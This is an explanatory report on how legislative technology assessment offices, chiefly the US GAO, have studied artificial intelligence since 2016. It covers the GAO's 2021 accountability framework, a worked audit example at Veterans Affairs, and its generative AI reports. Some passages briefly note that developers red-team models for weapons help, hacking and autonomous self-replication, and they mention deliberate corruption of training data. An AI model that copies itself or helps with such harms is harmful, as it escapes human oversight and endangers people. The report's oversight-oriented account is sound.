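# What parliaments' technology assessment offices have said about artificial intelligence since 2016

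## What is a legislative technology assessment, and who writes them?

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects, and of the options for dealing with them, for people who have to make decisions about it. Several legislatures keep an office or panel that does this work for their members, who would otherwise depend on ministries, companies and lobby groups for technical advice. Five of these bodies have written at length about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016:

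- the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises for Congress
- the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)
- the UK Parliament's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST)
- the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB)
- the French parliamentary office for science and technology (OPECST, from its French initials)

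The four European bodies belong to a network called EPTA, and the GAO is an associate member.

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began doing technology assessments in 2002 and in January 2019 gathered the work into its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team. According to the GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), STAA's staff grew from 49 in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025.

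### Assessments and their neighbours

The GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines a technology assessment as a thorough and balanced analysis of an innovation's "significant primary, secondary, indirect, and delayed interactions" with society, the environment and the economy, along with its present and foreseeable consequences. Because this includes indirect and delayed effects, an assessment of a face-matching program has to cover what police forces will do once such programs are cheap, as well as whether the program works. The GAO concedes that there is no single agreed way to do an assessment. Some rely on experts, while others involve the public.

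Other official documents can look like technology assessments. An audit starts from a public body and examines whether it is doing its job properly. The GAO is best known for its audits, and even STAA issued 67 of them between 2019 and early 2025, compared with 32 technology assessments. Both follow the GAO's quality standards, but in its plans for STAA, GAO (2019) promised further methods and standards for assessments, separate from those for audits.

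A research briefing is quicker to produce than a technology assessment and mostly gathers what others have established. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* uses IBM's definition of agentic AI. Some publications have features of both. POST's notes are short briefings with outside peer review, and the GAO publishes two-page "Spotlights" that take about three months.

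The executive publishes a government impact assessment alongside a proposal it wants to pass. The European Commission published one with its draft AI Act in April 2021, comparing several forms of regulation and defending the one it had chosen. A parliamentary office usually starts from the technology, often before anyone has drafted a bill, and has no proposal of its own to defend.

Finally, in a political inquiry, elected members take evidence, negotiate a text and vote on it. The European Parliament ran one through its Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age. STOA's *AI-related activities* presents the committee as an example of the Parliament's leading role in AI regulation. OPECST is close to this model because deputies and senators write its reports themselves. So is the German Enquete commission, a temporary Bundestag body in which members and outside experts study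 one subject together.

### How the offices differ

The times in this table are rough ones for a full report. Most of the offices also have shorter formats.

| Body | Who asks | Who writes | Who approves | Time | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO (STAA) | Committees, members, a law, or the GAO itself | GAO staff, with outside experts advising | The GAO, after comments from experts and agencies | Often over a year | Policy options; recommendations in audits |
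| STOA | Committees and members propose; the panel chooses | Mostly outside researchers under contract | The panel of members | Several months to over a year | Usually policy options |
| POST | Members, staff and others suggest; POST's board chooses | POST advisers and doctoral fellows | POST, after outside peer review | A few months | Evidence and issues, no recommendations |
| TAB | Bundestag committees propose; the research committee decides | Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and partners | The research committee accepts the report | Often about two years | Options for action |
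| OPECST | The leadership of either chamber, or a committee | Deputies and senators, with staff | The office's members, by vote | About a year or more | Recommendations |
| Enquete commission (temporary) | The Bundestag, by resolution | Members and outside experts | The commission, by vote, with dissents | About two years for the one on AI | Recommendations |

The column on approval matters most in deciding how much weight to give a statement. When STOA's panel publishes a study, neither the panel nor the Parliament adopts the researchers' opinions. The Bundestag's research committee likewise accepts a TAB report without endorsing its contents. Politicians from several parties vote on an OPECST report, however. The vote gives its recommendations political standing, and it also means that its authors had to persuade colleagues, which contract researchers do not have to do.

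### Policy options and recommendations

The GAO describes policy options as a menu of alternatives that policymakers could consider. "Policymakers" includes legislatures, agencies, standards bodies, industry and others, so an option need not be addressed to anyone in particular. In its handbook, the GAO tells its teams to settle a policy objective first and to word it so that it does not favour one course of action. The teams then assess each option on factors such as cost, legal implications, ease of implementation and possible unintended consequences. They present the opportunities and drawbacks of each option but do not rank the options overall.

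The GAO addresses each recommendation to someone in particular. Its October 2026 report on the Defense Department, *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer define roles, responsibilities and a meeting frequency for the forum that handles problems with responsible AI. The agency can agree or refuse, and the GAO then tracks what happens. Of the 210 recommendations in STAA's audits since 2019, agencies had agreed with 194 and implemented 94 by early 2025. Policy options can't be tracked this way because no one in particular is supposed to carry them out. They are also distinct from "matters for congressional consideration", which the GAO uses when it wants Congress itself to act and which its *Recommendations for Congress* defines as recommendations to Congress.

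The GAO offers options because, it argues, every course has trade-offs, and a nonpartisan office should lay them out and leave the choice to elected officials. That seems reasonable, but it gives readers no guidance on which options to choose. The GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists 16 options under four policy goals. One is to improve the sharing of threat information, and another is to restrict autonomous AI in consequential functions until it is certified. These would require very different things of a government, and the GAO expresses no preference between them. A legislator who cites a GAO assessment as support for a particular AI measure is therefore usually claiming more than the GAO wrote.

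Policy options are also fairly new in GAO assessments. By February 2021 only four assessments contained them, the earliest from November 2019. The policy ideas in the GAO's earlier *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came from participants in a two-day forum in July 2017, and the GAO cautioned that individual views in the report did not necessarily represent its own.

### One report, from letter to publication

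The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the environmental and human effects of generative AI, began with a request from two Democratic senators. On June 22, 2023, Markey and Peters (2023) wrote to the GAO asking for a detailed technology assessment of the harms of generative AI and how to mitigate them. They were evidently already reading the office's work, since a footnote in their letter cites a GAO Spotlight published nine days earlier.

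The senators attached 13 questions. Some were technical, such as how to protect training data from deliberate corruption, or how developers keep hackers from stealing their models. Others concerned the workers who label data, AI's effects on vulnerable people, and its electricity use. In the thirteenth, they asked what is known about risks from increasingly powerful AI, up to human extinction, and how to address them. They offered to work with the GAO's staff to adjust the scope.

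The GAO agreed to assess generative AI within days of the request. According to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*, its reply confirmed that the work was within its authority and that staff with the right skills would soon be available. The approach and timetable had not yet been decided.

Thirteen questions this broad would not fit in one report. The GAO planned a series of technology assessments and a separate audit of federal agencies' use of generative AI, according to EPTA's *Generative AI Technology Assessment* project page. One assessment covered commercial development. Another, on environmental and human effects, started in November 2023, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence* entry.

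The handbook divides any assessment into three stages, though the GAO warns that teams go back and forth between them. First, the team does a preliminary review of the literature and some early interviews, then sets the scope. It is supposed to write down what it has left out. Second, it chooses methods, data sources and outside experts, and sketches possible policy options. Third, it gathers and analyses the evidence, revising the plan as circumstances change. Before publication, the GAO seeks comments from outside experts and, where appropriate, federal agencies.

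The GAO's report covered AI's environmental effects, its human effects, and policy options for dealing with both. 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water* quotes the team's one-sentence account of its method. The team read agency papers and published research, talked to officials, companies and academics, attended AI conferences, and held a meeting of experts. The GAO listed no measurements of its own, so the report's quality depended on what companies and researchers had disclosed. The GAO acknowledged this, noting that developers were generally not reporting details of their energy and water use.

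The 47-page report came out on April 22, 2025, 22 months after the letter and 17 months after work began. Its options section had one part on environmental effects and one on human effects, and each began with the option of keeping the status quo. The environmental alternatives were better data collection and reporting, or encouraging more efficient hardware and models. The alternatives for human effects were wider use of existing frameworks for managing AI risk, or shared best practices and standards. The report gave examples of how to carry out each alternative and reasons it might fall short. For instance, better reporting might be difficult because companies may want to keep the figures private.

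The senators' thirteenth question was not among the report's three questions. Six days after the report was published, Senator Markey's office welcomed its findings in *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025) and urged colleagues to pass a bill on AI's environmental impacts that he had introduced more than a year before the report.

The GAO often begins an assessment on its own initiative, without a request, to anticipate what several committees will want to know. On the highlights pages, the April 2025 report is addressed to "congressional requesters" and the November 2026 report on cybersecurity to "congressional addressees", which usually means that no member had formally asked for it. Both reports used much the same method, though the team for the later one held an expert meeting that ran over several days.

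### The AI terms

Artificial intelligence has no settled definition, but the Defense Department's works for most purposes. The department defines it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns, making predictions or taking action.

People build most current AI with machine learning. Programmers repeatedly feed a model large amounts of data and adjust it until it can perform the task, rather than writing out every rule. A model trained on enough labelled X-rays can sort new ones, but if the labels were skewed, its results will tend to be skewed too.

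Generative AI is machine learning that produces new text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made it familiar to the public. Earlier reports mostly concern systems that classify or predict, such as face recognition and risk scoring, so their conclusions may not apply to chatbots.

AI agents, as the GAO defined them in 2026, can create content and also operate autonomously, carrying out complex tasks and making decisions as circumstances change. For example, while a chatbot can draft an email to a supplier, an agent can also find the supplier, send the email, read the reply and place the order. "Agentic AI" is the general name for systems with this kind of autonomy.

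Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a briefing from 2023 and one from 2026 may use the term for quite different models.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Experts disagree about how to test for it, and some doubt that the idea is useful. This doubt affects how the parliamentary offices treat the subject.

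### Main AI reports, 2016 to 2026

- June 2016: STOA publishes a foresight study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, such as robots and self-driving vehicles.
- March 2017: OPECST publishes a report on AI by a deputy and a senator.
- March 2018: the GAO publishes its assessment from the 2017 forum.
- December 2019 and November 2020: the GAO assesses AI in drug development and then in patient care.
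- 2020: STOA publishes studies on AI ethics and on AI under European data protection law. In October the Bundestag's Enquete commission on AI, with 19 members of parliament and 19 experts, delivers its final report.
- June 2021: the GAO issues its AI accountability framework, a set of practices for federal agencies and others that use AI.
- April 2023: TAB publishes a study of ChatGPT and similar language models.
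- June 2023: the GAO issues its GAO Spotlight on generative AI.
- December 2023 and January 2024: POST publishes an explainer on AI and a briefing on its policy implications.
- 2024: the GAO completes two assessments of generative AI. EPTA's members publish a joint report on AI and democracy, and in November OPECST returns to AI with a report on ChatGPT and what comes after it.
- 2025: the GAO follows its April assessment with a report on federal agencies' use of generative AI, which the GAO counts as the fourth in its series, and with a Spotlight on AI agents.
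- October and November 2026: the GAO reports on responsible AI in the Defense Department, then on November 20 publishes its assessment of AI and cybersecurity. By then EPTA lists a new German project on the potential and risks of AI agents.

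## How does the GAO's AI accountability framework work, and what preceded it?

In June 2021 the GAO published a framework for checking whether an AI system in government works properly. Until then, the GAO had mostly described AI and collected expert opinion on it, beginning with a two-day forum in July 2017.

### The 2017 forum

The GAO brought together 21 experts from universities, companies, government and nonprofit organisations. It sent them background papers on cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services, which it had chosen because they use AI for quite different purposes and the consequences can be serious.

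In cybersecurity, AI could find and patch software flaws and detect attacks faster than people can, but attackers could also use AI or tamper with defensive AI systems. Automated vehicles might reduce road deaths and help people who live far from public transport, but no one could guarantee that a vehicle would handle every situation. Banks and insurers were using AI to advise clients, set rates and watch for fraud, and they had to make sure AI credit decisions did not break fair-lending laws.

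Participants disagreed most openly about criminal justice. Police and courts were already using algorithms to predict where crimes would happen, match faces and estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The GAO cited a 2017 working paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, on using machine learning to decide who should await trial in jail. They estimated that it could cut crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without adding to crime. One participant pointed to reports of racial bias in an algorithm that courts and parole boards were using. Another argued that algorithms should be compared with current practice, not with perfection.

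The main risks across the sectors were biased or corrupted data, decisions that no one could explain, outdated laws and job losses. The GAO also warned that a few firms might come to own most of the data in a sector.

The GAO also concluded from the forum that AI would have far-reaching effects on society and the economy even if its capabilities advanced no further. This is useful to legislators because it gives them a reason to act that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. The report focused on the near term and discussed human-level AI only briefly, noting that some observers thought it was decades away.

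The GAO then published three assessments of AI in health care, on drug development (2019), patient care (2020) and medical diagnosis (2022). In the patient care assessment, it found that a tool built for one hospital system may be hard to extend to others with different patients, a finding it reused in the framework.

### How the GAO chose its practices

By 2021 there were many sets of principles for AI. Forty-six countries had adopted the OECD's, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the US Defense Department had five principles of its own. But there was little information on how an outside auditor could check whether anyone was following them. In *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, an article from the defence technology association AFCEA, the GAO's chief data scientist, Taka Ariga, described the framework as the first of its kind to turn such principles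 into practices, procedures and questions.

The work ran from February 2020 to June 2021. The GAO held a second forum in September 2020, with 23 experts from 20 organisations, and its staff conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. They listed the practices that came up and kept those that at least two independent sources called important for implementing an AI system. They also used their own judgement, compared the practices with federal auditing standards, and sent a draft to the forum's participants for comment.

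The framework has 31 key practices: nine on governance, eight on data, nine on performance and five on monitoring. Three of the performance practices appear twice, once for a system's components and once for the whole system, so there are slightly fewer distinct practices.

Two sources is a low bar, because it shows that some experts think a practice matters, but not that agencies which follow it get better AI. The GAO also calls its validation independent, although it sent the draft to the same forum participants whose views had gone into it. Most of the practices are hard to object to, but they are a summary of professional opinion, mostly from 2020 and earlier, and no one had tested them as a set.

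### The four principles

| Principle | Purpose | Key practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Make someone accountable for the system and set up processes to manage and oversee it | For the organisation: clear goals, roles and responsibilities, values, workforce, stakeholder involvement, risk management. For the system: specifications, legal compliance, transparency |
| Data | Ensure that data are reliable, representative and of good quality | For building the model: sources, reliability, categorisation, choice of variables, use of synthetic or filled-in data. For running the system: links between data streams, bias, security and privacy |
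| Performance | Produce results that match the programme's objectives | For each component: documentation, metrics, assessment, outputs. For the whole system: documentation, metrics, assessment, bias, human supervision |
| Monitoring | Keep the system reliable and relevant over time | Planning, drift, traceability, ongoing assessment of usefulness, conditions for wider use |

Each practice comes with questions to consider and a set of audit procedures. The procedures are nearly always to collect documents, review them, and then interview the people involved.

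Under governance, managers have to state what the system is for and who answers for it. An auditor asks how far the organisation has defined its tolerance for risk, collects organisation charts and the charters of oversight boards, and checks whether the people named in them could correct a fault in time. Participants in the 2020 forum suggested also collecting minutes to confirm that a board meets. They also wanted to see how the organisation handles appeals from people affected by the system's decisions. One participant's organisation took five years to resolve disputes.

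The data practices cover the data used to build the model and the data the system takes in once it is running. Auditors ask, for example, how developers separated training data from test data. If the two overlap, the model may do well in tests and badly in use. Auditors also sample the training data and do their own statistical analysis of the samples.

The choice of variables can matter as much as the quality of the data. The GAO describes a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that selected patients for extra care. The developers had left out race but used health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model gave them risk scores that were too low and missed people who could have benefited.

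To assess performance, auditors look at each component and then at whether the components work together. They also check whether the system performs differently for different groups of people. Auditors can run test cases through the model to see whether they get the results the developers reported. Reading the code is less practical; one forum participant warned that such an audit can take up to five years. The organisation also has to decide how closely people will supervise the system. A person may make every final decision, watch and step in when something goes wrong, or have no way to override the system. The GAO suggests closer supervision where the system could affect someone's civil rights.

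Monitoring is necessary because a system can get worse without anyone changing it. A forum participant gave the example of a model trained on traffic patterns from 2019, which might have been useless in 2020 because the pandemic had reduced traffic. Such changes are called drift, and the GAO expects an organisation to decide in advance how much of it to accept. Auditors ask for the monitoring plan, the statistical tests and the log of corrections, and ask whether the organisation has worked out when it would retire the system. A program that detects phishing emails needs more frequent checks than one that recognises objects, because fraudsters change their tactics.

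### An example: medical imaging at Veterans Affairs

Carol Harris, a GAO director, recommended the framework to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025 (Harris, 2025, *Veterans Affairs*). The VA, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, had reported 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 229 in 2024, of which 27 involved generative AI. One project, still in development, was to automate parts of medical imaging, including analyzing images and writing summary diagnostic reports.

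Harris summarised the framework but did not use it to audit the imaging project. An audit that followed the GAO's procedures would go roughly like this.

To assess governance, the auditor would first look in the department's plans for a measurable goal, such as faster reports with no increase in missed tumours, and check whether the tool does better than the current way of reading scans. The auditor would then review the risk management plan, any supplier contract and the documents showing who can suspend the tool, before interviewing both radiologists and managers. The department's inventory of AI uses might not help much, because the GAO found in December 2023 that it lacked some required information and that other entries were wrong. By September 2025 the VA had still not carried out the GAO's recommendation to fix it.

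For data, the auditor would ask for records showing which hospitals the training images came from, who labelled them, and which images the developers excluded. Most veterans are men, so the auditor would ask how many scans were of women. The VA would also have to produce its privacy assessment.

To assess performance, the auditor would need test results for the part that reads images, the part that writes reports, and the two together, since a tool might detect a tumour correctly and then leave it out of the report. The results should be broken down by sex, age and race. If a radiologist has to approve every report, the auditor would also ask for workload figures, because a radiologist with only a few seconds for each scan can't really supervise the tool.

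For monitoring, the VA would have to show how much drift it accepts, for instance after a hospital buys new scanners, and what it did when the tool went outside that range. To extend the tool from one hospital to the rest, the VA would need evidence that it works on their patients too.

By the end, the auditor would have a good idea of how carefully the VA was managing the tool, but would find it harder to judge whether the tool was good enough. The GAO does not specify an acceptable level of performance, because so much depends on the use. Two hospitals could accept very different rates of missed tumours and both satisfy the practice on defining metrics. The GAO also gives no specific criteria for cybersecurity or privacy risks.

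### When the model comes from a company

The framework works best for a system that an agency has built for one purpose, with data it can inspect. These conditions mostly don't hold when the agency buys access to a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT.

Staff might use the same model to summarise medical records, draft letters and write code. An auditor then has no single goal to measure it against and has to treat each use as a separate system. That's workable for the VA's imaging project but much less so for a chatbot that thousands of employees use however they like. Judging a system by its intended purpose also leaves out whatever else the model can do.

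The agency will also struggle to document the training data, since the company may be the only one that knows what was in it. Participants in the GAO's 2020 forum had warned that sellers might withhold code and data to protect trade secrets or the privacy of people whose records they had used. In 2023 the GAO repeated to a Senate committee that buying AI commercially limits access to key information.

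The framework's remedy is a contract that gives the agency enough access to "data, models, and parameters" for oversight and auditing. The GAO cites the example of the Canadian government, which keeps the right to examine and test proprietary software used in automated decisions. But a small contractor is more likely to agree to such terms than a company that sells the same model to millions of customers. The forum's participants also noted that most AI systems are hard to analyze directly, even when an auditor has the software, the data and the trained model.

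Responsibility is also harder to assign. The agency is accountable for the decisions it makes with the model, but the company can change the model. A new version may suddenly make the system behave differently, and the company holds the change log the auditor wants.

In its *AI Strategy* (2026), the GAO promises to meet the standards it applies to the agencies it audits, and it lists the 2021 framework among its guides. It plans to document the data sources and vendor systems behind each use of AI, and to have people review AI-generated content before it goes into an audit. As a customer for commercial models, however, it will rely on controls around the model, contract terms and the vendor's assurances to secure them. This is sensible and probably the best that most agencies can manage, but it requires more trust in vendors than the GAO had in mind in 2021.

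*GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, an article in the INTOSAI Journal, a magazine for national audit offices, presents the framework as flexible enough to adapt to evolving technologies. Its questions are that flexible. An agency can ask who is responsible for a system, or how anyone would notice it failing, whether the system scores loan applications or writes diagnostic reports. But the questions apply this widely partly because the GAO left out standards, which agencies need most when a new kind of system arrives.

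VA officials told the GAO in 2025 that existing federal AI policy might not account for generative AI, or might hinder its adoption, in areas such as cybersecurity, privacy and procurement. They were complaining about federal policy in general, not the GAO's framework. But the practices Harris offered the department in response came from that framework, which was written in 2021, before most agencies had any generative AI to manage.

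### Comparison with NIST's framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards, was preparing its own AI framework when the GAO's came out. A NIST official had taken part in the 2020 forum. In August 2021, the GAO's staff emailed NIST's drafters a link to the finished framework, saying they wanted to be sure NIST knew of it (Mayo 2021, *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework*). The email doesn't show whether the drafters used it.

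NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), a federal notice, describes it as a voluntary process for managing a wide range of potential AI risks. NIST divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Both frameworks include governance, and NIST's measure function overlaps with the GAO's performance and monitoring.

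NIST wrote its framework for organisations that want to manage their own risks, including the companies that develop AI. The GAO also wrote for managers, but its framework differs mainly in specifying the evidence that an outside auditor should collect. An agency could sensibly use NIST's framework to decide what to guard against and the GAO's to prepare for an inspection.

NIST has done more than the GAO to update its framework for general-purpose models. In July 2024 it published a supplement on the risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The GAO's August 2026 strategy still links to the June 2021 framework.

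## What did the GAO conclude about generative AI?

From June 2023 the GAO published a series of reports and short briefings on generative AI, rather than rewriting its accountability framework to cover it. Its main conclusion, which hardly changed over that time, was that generative AI could make many kinds of work much more productive, but that its benefits and risks are still unclear, partly because developers keep important information private. At first the GAO mostly passed on what developers said about their own models, but it later began to do its own counts and tests.

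### A short introduction, June 2023

The GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) on generative AI, published about six months after ChatGPT's release, explained what the technology is, how mature it was, and what good and harm it might do. More than 100 million people were already using generative AI. The GAO considered chatbots, virtual assistants and translation tools mature. One research hospital was testing a program that drafted replies to patients' questions.

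The GAO expected generative AI to help people summarise information and automate repetitive tasks. It cited studies in which the technology sped up office work and programming, although users might have to correct the results. It also raised concerns about trust and oversight, false information, copyright, privacy and national security. A system might be unable to remove personal data that someone wanted deleted. It was also unclear whether the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post would protect chatbot makers.

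At this stage the GAO raised questions for policymakers, such as what standards could help people judge the material used to train a model, but offered no policy options. The briefing only summarised what others had established, as a Spotlight is meant to do.

The GAO also stated that generative AI systems "are not cognitive and lack human judgment", and it repeated the line almost unchanged in July 2025. It gave no test for deciding whether a system is cognitive, so a legislator can't learn much from the statement about what these systems can do.

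### How the technology works, June 2024

A year later the GAO published the first of four reports for Senators Peters and Markey. The report covered what generative AI is and how companies develop it. The team searched publications from 2022 to 2024 and interviewed eight developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All eight had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage the risks of AI.

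The GAO found that, apart from its ability to create new content, generative AI differs from older AI mainly in scale. It needs far more training data, up to trillions of data points, and its models are much larger. The largest have hundreds of billions of parameters, the internal values a model learns in training. Performance generally improves as the data and the model grow.

Most chatbots use a transformer, a design that tracks how the words in a passage relate to one another. Many image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it until the picture matches the request. The GAO also described two designs that each use a pair of neural networks. In one, the networks compete to produce more convincing images. In the other, the first network reduces the data to a simpler form and the second rebuilds it.

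After the initial training, developers refine the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. In constitutional AI, a second AI system gives the feedback, following a short list of principles. The GAO noted that both methods can steer a model in harmful directions as well as good ones. Retrieval-augmented generation has the system look up outside sources to make its answers more accurate. Training one large model could occupy tens of thousands of processors for months and cost several hundred million dollars.

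Two of the GAO's less prominent findings matter more for oversight. It is usually harder to tell why a generative model produced a particular output than why an older AI system did. Larger models may also have abilities that no one could have predicted from smaller ones, and these may not be apparent until a developer has finished or released the model. If that is right, legislators can't rely on last year's models to judge this year's.

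The GAO was cautious about what people could do with generative AI. Its report explains how chatbots work and lists possible uses in software, business, education and health care. The GAO took these uses from the literature and did not confirm them or assess how mature they were, so the report is not enough to decide whether a hospital, for example, should use a chatbot. One expert told the GAO that many products need trained staff to supervise them.

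It also covered frontier models only briefly, saying they may pose greater risks related to fact checking and awareness of context. Four months later, the GAO reported that developers were testing their models for much more serious dangers.

### What developers say they do, October 2024

For its second report, the GAO asked how commercial developers try to make generative AI safe and trustworthy, what limits they run into, and where their training data come from. It interviewed the same eight companies and read their technical papers and model cards, in which developers describe a model and its limits.

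It identified five common practices:

- running benchmark tests, which are standard sets of questions or tasks
- having teams from several disciplines evaluate a model before release
- monitoring how people use the model afterwards
- red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws
- writing privacy and safety policies

Several developers said their red teams tested for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking ability, and for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself without human help.

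The GAO decided which practices were common by reading an October 2023 White House executive order on AI and the developers' own documents. It said that it did not evaluate whether the practices worked, and that their effectiveness "may not be fully known". The report therefore shows that leading companies said they tested their models, but provides almost no evidence that the tests made the models safer. It describes the practices as ones that "facilitate responsible development", which is more than this evidence supports.

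The experts the GAO consulted had doubts about several of the practices. One said a developer might not use a multidisciplinary team on all its models. Others pointed out that red teams can miss flaws and that a fix may not work. Researchers had found that benchmark results are hard to interpret without common standards, and that test questions can leak into the training data, so a model may have seen the answers. An expert also said benchmarks can help show how harmful a model may be, but none of the five examples in the report measures harm. They measure reasoning, mathematics, graduate-level knowledge and coding.

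Developers were fairly open in technical documents about their models' faults, acknowledging that a model may produce falsehoods that sound confident, show bias or be vulnerable to attack. But the GAO observed that when developers release a new version, they may not advertise these limits and may focus on its improvements.

The companies were much less open about training data. They collect public web pages, books, code and social media posts, buy other material from third parties, and use some of what their customers type. None of the eight companies gave the GAO details that the company had not already published. Many described their data as publicly available information from the internet, which may still be copyrighted. The companies also had internal rules for selecting data and removing sensitive material, but the GAO said it could not evaluate these rules because it could not see how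 the companies applied them. One expert thought that openness about training data had declined over time.

The GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, but for a study like this it depends largely on what companies choose to share. It couldn't easily have done much better with interviews alone.

### Energy and water, April 2025

The GAO's third report, on environmental and human effects, is the most substantial of the four, though the team had to rely on other people's estimates.

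Most of those estimates covered the electricity needed to train a model and the resulting carbon emissions. According to 404 Media, the GAO put training emissions at 552 tonnes of carbon for OpenAI's GPT-3, about 1,248 for Google's Gemma 2 and 8,930 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Training a model in the northwestern United States, where hydropower supplies 44 percent of the electricity, emits much less carbon than training it in the Midwest, where coal supplies 38 percent.

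There was less information on the use of models after training. A generative AI query costs ten times as much as an ordinary keyword search, according to one estimate. The GAO also reported that 250 million queries a day would use 1,100,836 gallons of water and as much electricity as 26,071 US households. That is about 17 millilitres of water per query, slightly more than a tablespoon, and roughly 3 watt-hours of electricity if a household uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day. The totals are less precise than they look because they depend on the estimate for a single query, which varies with the model, the hardware and the length of the answer.

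The GAO had firmer figures for data centres as a whole, which consumed about 4 percent of US electricity in 2022 and could reach 6 percent in 2026, according to the International Energy Agency. New ones often need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 to 800,000 households. The household comparison appears almost word for word in a 2024 paper by EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, a sign of how much the GAO relied on existing work. Cooling can take up to 40 percent of a data centre's energy, and the GAO, quoted by MeriTalk, said companies were trying to reduce this by submerging the hardware in fluid.

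But data centres also store photographs, run websites and process payments, and the GAO could not say how much of their electricity went to generative AI. More recent figures don't separate out generative AI either. AP's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (2026) reports a United Nations University estimate that the world's data centres used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than all but ten countries. The university expects their energy use, water use and pollution to double in four years as AI grows.

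### Five risks to people

Akin Gump's *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the five risks and challenges that the GAO chose to highlight:

- unsafe systems, which may give people false information, produce undesirable content or help someone do harm
- lack of data privacy, for instance when a company keeps personal details that a user has typed in
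- cybersecurity concerns, since attackers can target AI systems or make use of them
- unintentional bias, which models can pick up from their training data
- lack of accountability, because it may be hard to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong

The last of these matters mainly because it makes the others worse. Someone misled by a chatbot may not be able to tell whether the developer, the business that deployed it or the data is at fault. The list omits job losses, although the GAO mentioned displaced workers among its reasons for doing the study. It also omits human extinction, which Senators Markey and Peters had raised in their June 2023 letter to the GAO.

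The GAO said it was difficult to make definitive statements about these risks because generative AI was changing quickly and developers did not disclose some key technical information. It also called the systems "black boxes", meaning that even their designers do not fully understand how the systems produce outputs. As a result, developers and users can often deal with safety problems only as they arise.

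These obstacles would need different remedies. Congress could require companies to disclose their energy use or describe their training data. A disclosure law would not solve the black box problem, because developers can't explain how their models produce their outputs either. Finding an explanation depends on research. The pace of change is a particular problem for the GAO, whose team spent 17 months on this report while companies kept releasing new models.

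The GAO found too little information to say how large the risks of generative AI were, so its uncertainty is not evidence that they were small.

### The April 2025 policy options

The GAO set out three options for environmental effects and three for human effects.

| Option | How it might work | Points to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: keep the status quo | Companies go on improving hardware and models, and agencies continue their present efforts | Innovation may solve some problems at no extra cost, but knowledge is patchy and future demand uncertain |
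| Environment: improve data and reporting | Developers report energy, carbon and water use; manufacturers report the effects of making and disposing of equipment | Policymakers could see which effects to tackle, but companies may want secrecy, and generative AI is hard to separate from other computing |
| Environment: encourage innovation | Government encourages more efficient models and training; industry works on hardware | Progress may depend on better reporting, and industry may hold back until the costs are clearer |
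| People: keep the status quo | Governments continue the policies they have begun | Some policies are not fully in place, and general AI policies may miss problems specific to generative AI |
| People: encourage use of AI frameworks | Developers set rules for acceptable use; government promotes the GAO's and NIST's frameworks | Developers could manage risks more openly, but testing and outside review may be slow, costly or insufficient |
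| People: share best practices and set standards | Industry or standards bodies work out where standards would help most | Agreement among many parties takes time and money |

The GAO treats the status quo as a real option because it does not assume that government should act. Someone who expects chips and models to become much more efficient could reasonably choose that option for dealing with environmental effects. It is harder to defend as a response to companies that would not share information, which was the GAO's main difficulty.

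The other options are mild too. None of the examples in the GAO's summary would require a company to disclose anything. This was not unusual at the time. Even the bill Senator Markey introduced in February 2024 would have created a voluntary reporting framework, according to his office.

### Counting federal uses, July 2025

In the fourth report, an audit rather than a technology assessment, the GAO turned from companies to federal agencies and had better evidence. It selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI or planning to, and examined the inventories of AI uses that 11 of them had submitted to the White House budget office. The twelfth, the Defense Department, is exempt from submitting one.

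Between 2023 and 2024, the 11 agencies' reported uses of AI rose from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282, or from about 6 percent of the total to 25 percent. About 61 percent of the generative uses in 2024 were for internal support, such as improving written communications and summarising reports. Another 15 percent were for government services and 9 percent for health. In one project, the Department of Health and Human Services planned to extract information from publications to find polio outbreaks in places previously thought free of the disease.

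These inventories include systems that are not in use. Of the 282 generative uses, 84 were at the first stage, in which an agency has described a need and a purpose, and agencies were still buying or developing another 75. Only the remaining 123 had reached testing or operation, and some of those had already been retired. A small experiment and a chatbot for a whole department also each count as one use.

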